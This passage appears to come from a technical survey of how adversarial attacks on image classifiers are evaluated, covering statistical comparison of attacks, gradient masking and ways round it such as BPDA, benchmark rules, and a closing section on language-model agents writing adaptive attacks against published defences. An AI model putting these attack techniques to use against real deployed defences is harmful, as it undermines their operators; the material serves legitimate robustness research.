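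3. Set each colour channel of a new pixel to 0 or 1, whichever the sign of the gradient favours.
4. Keep the swap only if it lowers the loss that GRS minimises. Otherwise, try another swap.
5. Continue until the network makes an error or the steps run out.

Two settings called temperatures control how closely GRS follows the gradient's rankings, one for the pixels it restores and one for the pixels it adds. At a low temperature it nearly always picks the top-ranked pixels, and at a high temperature it picks almost at random. The inventors divided the images like this:

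| Use | CIFAR-10 test images | ImageNet validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing settings | 0–999 | 0–499 |
| Measuring how reliable the gradient is | 1000–1999 | 0–499 |
| Final comparison | 2000–3999 | 1000–1999 |

For five of the larger CIFAR-10 networks, the final comparison used only 1,000 of the 2,000 images. The test images from 4000 onwards remain unused, so they could provide a fresh test if someone disputed the result.

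A range such as "images 0–499" identifies the images only if readers know the order. Some software sorts ImageNet's validation images by class, with 50 images in each, so this range would cover just ten of the 1,000 classes. A list of file names shows exactly which images were used, and taking one image from each class, as Shirian and colleagues did, keeps the classes balanced.

The inventors first chose the basic design on three CIFAR-10 networks, including the rule for accepting swaps and the temperature for adding pixels. They then tried nine variants on two robust ImageNet networks, with k = 50 and 10,000 steps. The main results on the 500 selection images were:

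| Version | Robust accuracy, Salman ResNet-50 | Robust accuracy, Wong ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| GRS₀, the starting version | 10.6% | 9.6% |
| Restore at temperature 1, add at 4 | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| Restore at 1, add at random | 8.8% | 8.2% |
| Restore at 1, add at random, no repeats | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Restore at 1, add at 4, no repeats (final GRS) | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| Restore at 1, add at 1, no repeats | 13.0% | 11.0% |

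"No repeats" means that GRS can't propose a pixel again until it has accepted a swap. GRS₀ restores pixels at temperature 4, allows repeats and uses a quarter of its steps to adjust colours. The other versions in the table use every step for swaps.

The final version beat GRS₀ by 3.2 and 1.8 points on the selection images. The gains on the evaluation images were:

| Network | Gain, one seed | Gain, average of three seeds |
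|---|---|---|
| Salman ResNet-50 (used for selection) | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Wong ResNet-50 (used for selection) | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Salman ResNet-18 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| XCiT-S12 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

On the two selection networks, the average gain with one seed was about 2.5 points on both the selection and the evaluation images. With three seeds, it was 2.2 points on the evaluation images. If all nine variants had been equally good, the best would still have scored roughly 0.6 points above the average by chance. The real improvement is clearly larger than that, but the measurements are too noisy to exclude a selection effect of half a point. Images 0–499 were also used to study the gradient before the variants were chosen, so the count of nine understates how much those images influenced the design.

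In percentage points, the gains are smaller on the networks that were not used to choose the settings, but GRS₀ also leaves a different number of images unbroken on each network. Relative to GRS₀'s robust accuracy, the three-seed gain is about 24% on Salman ResNet-50, 22% on Wong ResNet-50 and 22% on Salman ResNet-18, all of which are robust convolutional networks. It is only about 5% on the transformer XCiT-S12 and 7% on the standard ResNet-50. The settings therefore carried over well to a similar network but helped less on the other ImageNet networks. On CIFAR-10 they made no difference overall, since GRS and GRS₀ each broke exactly 256 images that the other missed.

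The evidence that GRS was the best of the nine variants is weaker. GRS beat the version that adds pixels at random by seven images on one network and one image on the other. But both versions clearly beat GRS₀, so choosing the wrong one of the two would have made little difference.

### Paired tests

The main comparison is between GRS and sparse-AutoAttack, a three-member ensemble modelled on AutoAttack. Two members are versions of sPGD, a sparse form of projected gradient descent, and the third is Sparse-RS, a random search that doesn't use gradients. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, GRS used up to 30,000 forward passes per image and the ensemble up to 70,000.

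On a robust CIFAR-10 network by Gowal and colleagues, GRS left a robust accuracy of 4.6% and the ensemble 6.3%. Both attacks ran on the same 2,000 images, so the evaluator can compare them image by image. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

| | Ensemble failed | Ensemble broke the image |
|---|---|---|
| GRS failed | 77 | 15 |
| GRS broke the image | 49 | 1,859 |

The last cell includes images that the network misclassified before any attack. The 1,936 images with the same result under both attacks give no indication of which is stronger, so the McNemar test uses only the other 64. If the attacks were equally strong, each of these images would be equally likely to fall to GRS alone or to the ensemble alone, like a coin toss. With b images broken only by GRS and c broken only by the ensemble, the lead in standard errors is

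z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (49 − 15) / √64 = 4.25.

The exact version of the test calculates the coin-toss probability directly. A split at least as uneven as 49 to 15, in either direction, has a probability of about 1 in 40,000.

An unpaired test treats the two scores as if they came from different random samples of 2,000 images. The standard error of the difference is then

√( (0.046 × 0.954 + 0.063 × 0.937) / 2,000 ) ≈ 0.72 percentage points,

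so the same 1.7-point lead is only 2.4 standard errors. The unpaired test is less sensitive because it includes the variation in how hard the images are, which affects both attacks alike and cancels when the comparison is paired.

Whether a lead is convincing can depend on pairing the results by image. On the ImageNet XCiT-S12, GRS led the ensemble by 2.0 points on 1,000 images, with 50 images broken only by GRS and 30 only by the ensemble. The lead is 2.2 standard errors with pairing and 1.0 without it. Readers can't calculate the paired figure from two robust accuracies, which is a good reason to publish the result for every image. Per-image results also let later researchers compare a new attack with an old one without rerunning the old one.

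When both attacks break nearly every image, the comparison depends on the few images that only one of them breaks. On the standard ImageNet ResNet-50 at k = 100, the ensemble broke six images that GRS missed, and GRS broke none that the ensemble missed. If the two attacks were equally effective, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 3%. With five images instead of six, the probability would be 6%, above the usual 5% threshold.

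A result above the threshold doesn't show that two attacks are equally strong. On Salman ResNet-50, GRS broke 15 images that the ensemble didn't, and the ensemble broke 16 that GRS didn't. The measured difference is 0.1 points, but the true difference could plausibly be as large as about one point in either direction.

### The main comparison and multiple tests

The inventors tested GRS in 18 main settings, each a combination of a network and a pixel budget. At the 5% threshold, GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble in eight settings and significantly weaker in one, with no significant difference in the other nine. If the attacks had been equally strong in every setting, chance would have produced about one significant result in 18 tests, so it can't account for the nine significant results.

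The Bonferroni correction, which is strict, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/18, or about 0.3%. Six of GRS's eight wins and its one loss remain significant at this threshold, but the wins on XCiT-S12 and one of the CIFAR-10 networks do not. The correction matters less during tuning, because a setting that wins by luck on the tuning images does not carry that advantage over to the evaluation images.

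The inventors also pooled the 13 CIFAR-10 settings, in which GRS alone broke 455 images and the ensemble alone broke 263. The test then gives GRS a lead of more than seven standard errors. But this total counts the same images repeatedly, and an image that only GRS can break on one network may well behave the same way on a similar network, so pooling exaggerates the evidence. Treating each setting as one observation instead gives GRS an average lead of 1.05 points with a standard error of 0.40, or 2.6 standard errors. This still treats related networks as independent, but it is better evidence of whether GRS would also win on another network.

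Tuning to particular networks doesn't explain GRS's wins. In the five settings whose networks and pixel budgets its inventors had used for selection, GRS won once, lost once and tied three times. In the other 13, it won seven times and never lost.

Unequal tuning is a more serious concern. All but one of the rival attacks ran with the settings from their published code, while GRS was tuned by a search on the same kinds of networks. This matters most for σ-zero, which led AttackBench's ℓ0 rankings but failed to break 19–37% of the images on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks. σ-zero minimises the number of changed colour values instead of pixels, so a version tuned for pixel budgets might have done better. The comparison with the ensemble is more convincing, since the ensemble had more than twice as much computation. With nearly equal computation, GRS₀ beat the ensemble in eight of the 13 CIFAR-10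 settings, lost in one and tied in four.

### Seeds

Random starting points and random proposals make an attack's score vary from run to run. On Salman ResNet-50, three seeds of GRS gave robust accuracies of 7.7%, 7.6% and 8.5%. Across the five ImageNet networks at k = 50, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points.

The main tables use seed 0, which happened to favor the attack slightly. On all five networks, it gave a robust accuracy 0.1 to 0.3 points lower than the average of the three seeds, which is enough to change a close result. On Salman ResNet-18, GRS beats the ensemble with seed 0 (4.0% robust accuracy against 4.2%) but only ties with it on average. On the standard ResNet-50, GRS was significantly weaker than the ensemble with one of the three seeds.

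Evaluators should fix the list of seeds in advance and report the average and spread of the results. Picking the best of three seeds makes an attack look better by about 0.85 standard deviations, or 0.4 points if the standard deviation is 0.5 points. The McNemar test already includes some of this variation if each image gets its own random draws, because chance then adds images that only one attack breaks. More seeds reduce the noise but don't replace more images or networks.

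Counting an image as broken if any seed succeeds treats the seeds as restarts, which can be a good use of computation. In a test on 700 ImageNet images, Shirian and colleagues raised APGD-ℓ1's success rate from 88.7% with one run to 92.4% with five. Two runs of GRS₀ with 10,000 steps each also beat a single run of 23,000 steps in nine of 13 CIFAR-10 settings.

### One setting for all networks or one for each

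The choice between a single setting and separate ones can reverse a ranking. Suppose two attacks run on two networks and leave these robust accuracies:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A, small steps | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Attack A, large steps | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| Attack A, best steps for each network | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Attack B, either step size | 43% | 43% | 43% |

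Attack B performs better if the evaluator must use one setting per attack for both networks, but attack A performs better if the evaluator can tune each attack for each network. Both results are correct, but they are useful to different people.

A single setting is fairer when the attack is meant as a standard test for new defences, because most users will run it without tuning. A single setting is also right for transfer attacks that can't query the victim model, although the attacker can still use a different setting for each surrogate.

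Separate settings make sense for an attacker who has the weights and plans to attack one network many times. The comparison then has to include the passes used for tuning. Twenty trials on 1,000 selection images, at 200 passes per image, take four million passes. That adds 400 passes for each of 10,000 evaluation images to the attack's own 200. An untuned competing attack should therefore get 600 passes per image, or its own search of 20 trials.

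Some attacks use different settings for different broad types of network. In the GRS comparison, Sparse-RS used a different loss function and initial number of swapped pixels on robust networks than on standard ones, whereas GRS used the same settings throughout. Choosing settings by network type is fair if the attacker can tell which type they face and the other attacks may use the same information.

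Researchers can also apply the stricter rule to their own method. *SORA*, which presents a training method for defences, used one group of settings for its own method across all datasets and network designs but allowed adjustments for the rival methods. This makes a win for its method more convincing, provided that the rivals actually get the extra tuning. They got none on the set of greyscale tissue images, where settings carried over from colour photographs are especially likely to be unsuitable.

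## How defences come to fit the attacks that test them

Developers of a defence choose its training method, stopping point and many smaller details, usually by checking how well the network withstands some attack. The network may then resist that attack much better than other attacks. This affects comparisons of attacks as well as claims about defences, since an attack looks weak on networks built to withstand it.

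### Training on single-step attacks

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every batch of training images needs its own attack. Ten steps of PGD take ten forward and ten backward passes before each training step. The alternative that takes the least computation is to train on the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), but this can fail suddenly. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network still resists single-step attacks but loses nearly all its robustness to attacks with several steps.

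Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM and with several proposed remedies. One of these, RS-FGSM, starts the step from a random point near the image. Another, their own, adapts the norm used in training. The robust accuracies below are for AutoAttack, averaged over three seeds:

| ε | FGSM, unaltered images | FGSM, robust accuracy | RS-FGSM, robust accuracy | Adaptive norm, robust accuracy |
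|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.86% | 61.58% | 54.85% | 62.12% |
| 8/255 | 84.89% | 0.00% | 35.77% | 42.43% |
| 12/255 | 80.23% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 32.13% |
| 16/255 | 74.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 25.89% |

The collapse cannot be detected from accuracy on unaltered images. At 8/255, the FGSM-trained network classifies 84.89% of these images correctly, about five points more than the adaptive-norm network. RS-FGSM is unreliable even at 8/255. In another set of runs in the same paper, RS-FGSM networks had 0% robust accuracy under PGD at that budget, so whether they collapse probably depends on small differences in training.

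FGSM would find the worst possible change if the loss were linear throughout the allowed region. It follows the gradient at the original image to a single point, and training on FGSM lowers the loss only at that point. A network can lower the loss there by becoming robust everywhere in the region, or by curving its loss so that the gradient at the original image no longer leads to the harmful changes. An attack that recomputes the gradient after every small step can still find those changes.

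Mehouachi and Jabari relate the collapse to how concentrated the gradient is. For a gradient g with d entries, they compute

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²,  cos θ = √(PR₁ / d),

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the direction of the FGSM step. PR₁ is the effective number of entries in the gradient, the same measure that Shirian and colleagues applied to image changes. If a CIFAR-10 gradient is spread over all 3,072 entries equally, θ is zero. If it is effectively confined to a tenth of them, θ is 72 degrees, and most of the FGSM step goes into pixel values that hardly affect the loss.

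PR₁ fell sharply when catastrophic overfitting began. The timing alone doesn't show that concentrated gradients cause the collapse, but the proposed remedy provides better evidence. It makes smaller changes than FGSM to pixels with small gradients, especially when the gradient is concentrated, and it prevented the collapse in 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). However, with a different network and a weaker setting of the remedy, training on CIFAR-100 still collapsed late in the run.

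Developers who test a network with a multi-step attack as it trains can often keep a version saved before its robustness drops. In one run that used FGSM and two extra techniques, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37. The network saved at epoch 33 had 39.21% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Networks trained against sparse PGD

Training on a multi-step attack can produce a similar mismatch. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which introduced the GRS attack, also tested two CIFAR-10 networks called sAT and sTRADES. Their developers had trained them on the gradient-based attack sparse PGD. The tests allowed 20 changed pixels and compared sparse PGD with the random search Sparse-RS:

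| Network | Robust accuracy, two versions of sparse PGD | Robust accuracy, Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|
| sAT | 75.4% and 75.0% | 35.2% |
| sTRADES | 84.0% and 80.5% | 61.4% |

On nine other robust networks, none trained on sparse PGD, the better of that attack's two versions was always within seven points of Sparse-RS and was stronger on five.

The gradients of sAT and sTRADES are misleading. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the gradient's prediction for changing one more pixel with the true effect on the margin. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 on the nine other networks, but −0.29 on sAT and −0.13 on sTRADES. Sparse PGD moves to each new image whether or not the loss has improved, so errors from bad predictions can accumulate. Sparse-RS avoids this problem because it keeps a change only if the loss improves.

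The misleading gradients also affect three other attacks, σ-zero, PGD₀ and GreedyPixel, which left between 73% and 79% of the images unbroken on sAT. An evaluator who ran these alongside sparse PGD might take the agreement between five results as confirmation, although all five depend on the same gradients.

Training on sparse PGD considerably improved robustness, but testing with sparse PGD alone greatly overstates the improvement. Even under sparse PGD, Sparse-RS and GRS combined, sAT kept a robust accuracy of 31.9% and sTRADES 56.3%, while none of the nine other networks exceeded 11.1%.

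Including these two networks, sAT and sTRADES, in the average reverses the ranking of sparse PGD and Sparse-RS. Across the other nine networks, average robust accuracy is 9.7% under the better version of sparse PGD and 11.2% under Sparse-RS, so sparse PGD looks stronger. Across all eleven, the averages are 22.1% and 18.0%, and Sparse-RS looks stronger. A table of results should therefore state which attack each network's developers used in training.

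### Gradient masking

sAT and sTRADES acquired their misleading gradients during training, but many defences have gradient masking built into their design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call the gradients of such defences "obfuscated". They distinguish three kinds and give a way round each:

| Kind | Cause | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
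| Shattered gradients | a step without a useful derivative, or numerical errors | Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) |
| Stochastic gradients | randomness in the network or its input | average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | a long loop of repeated computation | search only among inputs that the loop leaves unchanged |

A defence might round every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification. The values 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so the derivative is zero and PGD doesn't change the image. BPDA applies the rounding on the forward pass but treats it as the identity function when computing the gradient. The attack can then raise 0.52 by 8/255 to 0.551, which the defence rounds to 0.6. The rounding turns a change of 0.03 into a change of 0.1 in the network's input, so it may even help the attacker.

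The forward pass has to stay exact. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation on both the forward and backward passes was much less effective and sometimes didn't work at all.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attackers, but without mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Four of the seven had 0% accuracy under attack, and two others had 5% and 9%. Some of these defences were meant to be combined with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defence alone. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. One of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

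Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change doesn't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- A larger perturbation budget doesn't increase the success rate.

The results for sAT show the second sign clearly, since Sparse-RS uses only the network's scores and still succeeds on far more images than sparse PGD does. But these signs don't identify every case, and a weak attack can produce some of them on a network with good gradients.

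### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers that included tests with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They also broke all thirteen of the recent defences they took from major conferences, although nearly all of these had been tested with adaptive attacks. Most were no more robust than a baseline network.

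Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so their result can't be used to estimate what share of all defences would fail. However, they reported on every defence they selected, and the original developers acknowledged the attacks in all but one case, where nobody replied.

The earlier tests often reused an attack that had broken a previous defence without adapting it to the new one. Others maximised a loss that did not reliably indicate whether an attack had succeeded, which can happen with cross-entropy, so even an attack that found the maximum could have missed an adversarial example.

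The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Most were close to ordinary gradient descent with a better-chosen loss, and none needed a new technique. Tramèr and colleagues looked for the one or two components that a complicated defence depended on and attacked those directly. Where gradients were unusable, a black-box attack sometimes worked better. One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the output jump. It is also the RobustBench entry that lost much of its measured robustness to Square Attack with thirty restarts.

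Several developers had also claimed that their defence worked even better when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. The added defence can prevent the attack used in training from finding adversarial examples, so the network learns from images that are too easy to classify.

### Checking whether an attack has failed

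An evaluator who sees a high robust accuracy needs to know whether the network is robust or the attack has broken down. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), provide six automatic checks for gradient-based attacks:

| Failure | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | the gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Stochastic gradients | the loss varies by at least 10% on average over 100 random points very close to the image | average over random draws |
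| Implementation error | the final image isn't adversarial, although an earlier one was | return the best image found |
| Attack that hasn't converged | the best loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten iterations | change the step size or run more iterations |
| Non-adaptive attack | the image fools a simplified copy of the defence but not the defence itself | include the whole defence in the attack |
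| Search stuck in a bad region | the attack fails even with no limit on the change | change the loss |

The convergence check compares recent progress with progress over the whole run. If L̂(t) is the best loss found by iteration t of n, where lower is better for the attacker, the check computes

D = |L̂(n) − L̂(n − 10)| / (largest L̂ − smallest L̂)

and warns the evaluator if D is at least 1%. If the best loss fell from 5 to 1 over the run, and from 1.2 to 1 in the last ten iterations, D is 0.2/4, or 5%. That attack needs more iterations or a different step size. An attack that got stuck early would pass this check, because its loss has also stopped changing, so the last check in the table is needed as well.

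The order of the checks saves computation. An evaluator first tests a small random set of images for shattered and stochastic gradients, fixes any problem, and only then runs the full attack. The next three checks use the record of that run. If they find nothing and the attack still fails, the evaluator runs it again with no limit on how much it can change the image.

Pintor and colleagues found the implementation error in the PGD code of four popular libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. AutoAttack has a related problem in transfer tests. When it fails to fool the surrogate model, it returns the original image, even though one of the altered images it tried might have fooled the victim model.

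They re-evaluated seven defences with these checks, then found that the robustness claims of six more networks from a widely used benchmark might be unreliable. Passing all the checks doesn't prove that a network is robust, because the checks detect only known failures. The remedies for a non-adaptive attack and a badly stuck search are hard to automate, because each defence needs a suitable loss worked out by hand. In a comparison of attacks, the checks are most useful before the final scoring, when an attack that ranks last because of a bug or too few iterations can still be repaired or reported as faulty.

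### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

Networks that avoid a sudden collapse can still suffer from robust overfitting, a slower decline in robust accuracy on new images. Mehouachi and Jabari observed it in their 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and suggest stopping training early as one way to limit it.

Developers who stop training early have to choose an epoch. They usually save the network at intervals and keep the version, or checkpoint, with the highest robust accuracy. If they measure this on the test images, the selection inflates the defence's reported robust accuracy, just as tuning an attack on its evaluation images inflates the attack's reported success rate.

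The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. If 200 equally good checkpoints have robust accuracy near 50% and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, the highest score overestimates robust accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points on 10,000 test images and 1.4 points on 1,000. These biases are small, but in a benchmark that Mehouachi and Jabari used, the top four single-step training methods were within 0.4 points of one another under AutoAttack.

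That benchmark avoids the bias by setting aside 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for validation. It keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on those images under ten-step PGD, and uses the 10,000 test images only for the final score. Mehouachi and Jabari also used the validation images to choose among five settings of their own method. With checkpoints chosen by validation accuracy, networks trained on plain FGSM reached 37.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack instead of zero. Their design and training schedule also differed from those of the networks that collapsed, so early stopping may not explain the whole difference.

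Separate images don't prevent the choice from fitting the attack, however. These are some of the benchmark's CIFAR-10 results:

| Training method | Robust accuracy, 50-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 54.17% | 50.49% |
| LIET (single-step) | 55.97% | 49.99% |
| PGD | 46.31% | 44.33% |
| SSAT (single-step) | 51.46% | 38.33% |

SSAT is five points ahead of plain PGD training under 50-step PGD but six points behind it under AutoAttack. LIET also falls behind PGD training with averaged weights when the test changes, though by much less. Testing with 50 PGD steps instead of ten does little to reveal this problem because the two attacks are largely the same. A small validation test with a different kind of attack, such as Square Attack, would be a better safeguard.

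Averages can also hide an occasional training run in which robustness collapses. Another single-step method, ELLE, had a mean robust accuracy of 32.46% under AutoAttack over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. A spread that large suggests that one of the three networks had almost no robustness.

### Training settings that help against one attack and hurt against another

Developers who never use adversarial training can still fit a network to a particular attack through ordinary settings. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, varied the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move in each training step. They attacked the resulting networks at 8/255 in two ways. The transfer attack used ten surrogates, and Square Attack could make 500 queries. For a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the results included:

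| Learning rate | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, transfer attack | Robust accuracy, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |

Researchers who tested only the network in the first row would conclude that Square Attack is much stronger than the transfer attack, but with the default learning rate they would conclude the opposite.

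Zimmer and Karame explain this through smoothness, meaning how slowly the gradient changes as the image changes. High learning rates tend to produce smoother networks. The surrogates are also fairly smooth, because they were trained with default settings, so a change that fools them is likely to fool a smooth victim. A victim trained with a low learning rate has gradients that point in directions nearly unrelated to the surrogate's, so the attack transfers poorly. But smaller changes can fool a less smooth network, so it is easier to attack by querying it directly.

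The trade-off on ImageNet was similar in kind but much worse. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised robust accuracy against the transfer attack from 11% to 20%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 69% to 47%.

Zimmer and Karame then searched for settings that work against both attacks. They used a genetic algorithm to test 100 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size, aiming for high accuracy on unaltered images and a high value for the lower of the two robust accuracies. For a single network, the chosen settings gave robust accuracies of 51% against the transfer attack and 30% against Square Attack, compared with averages of 8% and 28% for the networks from the earlier experiments.

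Zimmer and Karame ran both attacks on 1,000 random test images and used 20% of the data for validation during training, but they don't mention separate images for the search. If the search used the test images, its best results are biased upwards. For 100 equally good settings, the bias would be about 1.3 points if their scores had a correlation of 0.9, and up to 4 points if the scores were independent. That is too small to explain the 43-point gain against the transfer attack, but it could account for the whole two-point gain against Square Attack. Comparing the best of 100 networks with an average also favours the tuned network.

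A bigger limitation is that the attacker doesn't respond to the defence. All ten surrogates used default training settings. An attacker who knew that the victim's learning rate was low could train surrogates the same way, which might restore much of the transfer. The limit of 500 queries is also a tenth of what AutoAttack allows Square Attack. In the same comparison, adversarially trained networks did 18 points better against the transfer attack and 38 points better against Square Attack, so the tuned settings are at best a partial defence that takes little extra compute.

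### What RobustBench admits and excludes

RobustBench tries to keep gradient masking off its leaderboard by restricting which networks can enter. The rules that Croce and colleagues published in 2021 require that a classifier

- has gradients that are generally not zero,
- always gives the same output for the same image, and
- doesn't run an optimisation loop while classifying.

These rules correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradients. Classifiers that round their inputs can have zero gradients, and BPDA is hard to standardise because it needs a new approximation for each defence. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy and changes the meaning of robust accuracy, because a classifier can get the same image right on one run and wrong on the next. With an optimisation loop, the gradient is very difficult to compute or takes a lot of computation.

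Croce and colleagues argue that such defences usually make attacks harder without making the network much more robust, and that no standard test was known to work reliably across them. They preferred a reliable leaderboard to one open to every defence. They acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard, and promise to lift them if reliable standard tests become available.

The rules exclude some useful ideas along with the bad ones. Randomised defences are ineligible, although randomisation can improve robustness and some methods use it to prove a lower bound on robust accuracy. Defences that clean up each image by optimisation before classifying it are also ineligible, whether or not they work. The leaderboard therefore ranks mostly adversarially trained networks, and its top entry isn't necessarily the most robust defence of any kind.

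RobustBench's rules select networks on which gradients are likely to be useful, so they favour white-box gradient attacks over random search. An attack that ranks first on these networks may do badly on the defences that the rules exclude.

AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a network that meets all three rules. RobustBench therefore displays a warning when the test looks unreliable, for example when Square Attack fools the network on many images where the gradient attacks failed. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures. They also invite other researchers to submit stronger attacks and report the lowest robust accuracy from any of them in a separate column.

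### Standard tests and adaptive attacks

The main advantage of a standard test is that it makes scores comparable. If two networks face the same AutoAttack, the difference between their scores doesn't depend on who ran the attack. Croce and colleagues point to RobustML, an earlier site that relied entirely on volunteers to attack the listed defences, which they did too rarely to keep the site up to date.

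The main weakness is that developers know the test in advance and can fit their defence to it without intending to. A developer might train 20 versions of a network, all with the same true robust accuracy. AutoAttack misses some adversarial examples on each version, and the share it misses has a standard deviation of one percentage point across versions. The highest-scoring version then looks about 1.9 points more robust than a typical one, only because AutoAttack misses more on it. A larger test set or fresh images won't correct this, since AutoAttack would miss the same kinds of adversarial examples.

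An adaptive attack can find weaknesses that the standard test misses, but the result depends heavily on the attacker's skill and effort. Suppose one defence keeps 50% robust accuracy after an expert has attacked it for a month, and another keeps 60% after its own developers have attacked it for an afternoon. The second score is higher but is weaker evidence of robustness. Developers also have little incentive to break their own defence.

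Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Their evidence shows only that one fixed attack isn't enough. A program could still choose among many strategies, as A³ does, and the checks by Pintor and colleagues automate part of the diagnosis. Neither A³ nor these checks can be relied on to analyse a completely new defence.

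A standard test is better than an adaptive attack for ranking many similar networks, as long as small differences in score aren't taken too seriously. A claim that a new kind of defence works needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, preferably by someone other than the defence's developers. If that attack succeeds within the threat model, its result overrides the standard score.

### AI agents as attackers

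*AutoAdvExBench*, published in March 2025, tested whether language models could write adaptive attacks themselves. To find real defences, Carlini and colleagues narrowed more than 600,000 research papers down to 211 suitable defence papers with public code. They got the code from only 46 of these to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 simpler implementations that were written for a self-study course to be easy to analyse.

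The language model receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the perturbation budget. Carlini and colleagues count an attack as successful if it reduces accuracy to below half its original value. Their agent, a language model that can run code and edit files, works through four steps. On the 51 real implementations, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far:

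| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get its output | 31 |
| Make the defence differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working single-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a working multi-step attack | 11 |

The final success rate was about 21%. Half of the 40 failures came at the first step, before the model had tried an attack. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, mainly because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. When a defence had obfuscated gradients and the single-step attack worked but the multi-step attack didn't, the agent never found the right fix.

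The models did much better on the course exercises than on the real implementations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises (75%) but only about 13% of the real implementations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on the real implementations but broke only 13 of the exercises (54%). A benchmark made only of exercises would therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order for practical use.

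These results date from early 2025. Much of the difficulty was getting old research code to run, and coding agents have improved greatly since then. Carlini and colleagues had already noted that scores on SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from 4% to 55% in less than a year. The cost was low even then, between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence depending on the model.

Evaluators could make adaptive attacks more comparable by giving the same capable agent the same instructions, time and computation for every defence, so that differences in human skill would matter less. But developers who could run that agent while designing their defences could select the versions it fails to break. Evaluators would then need to keep some attacks or agents private, or replace them regularly.
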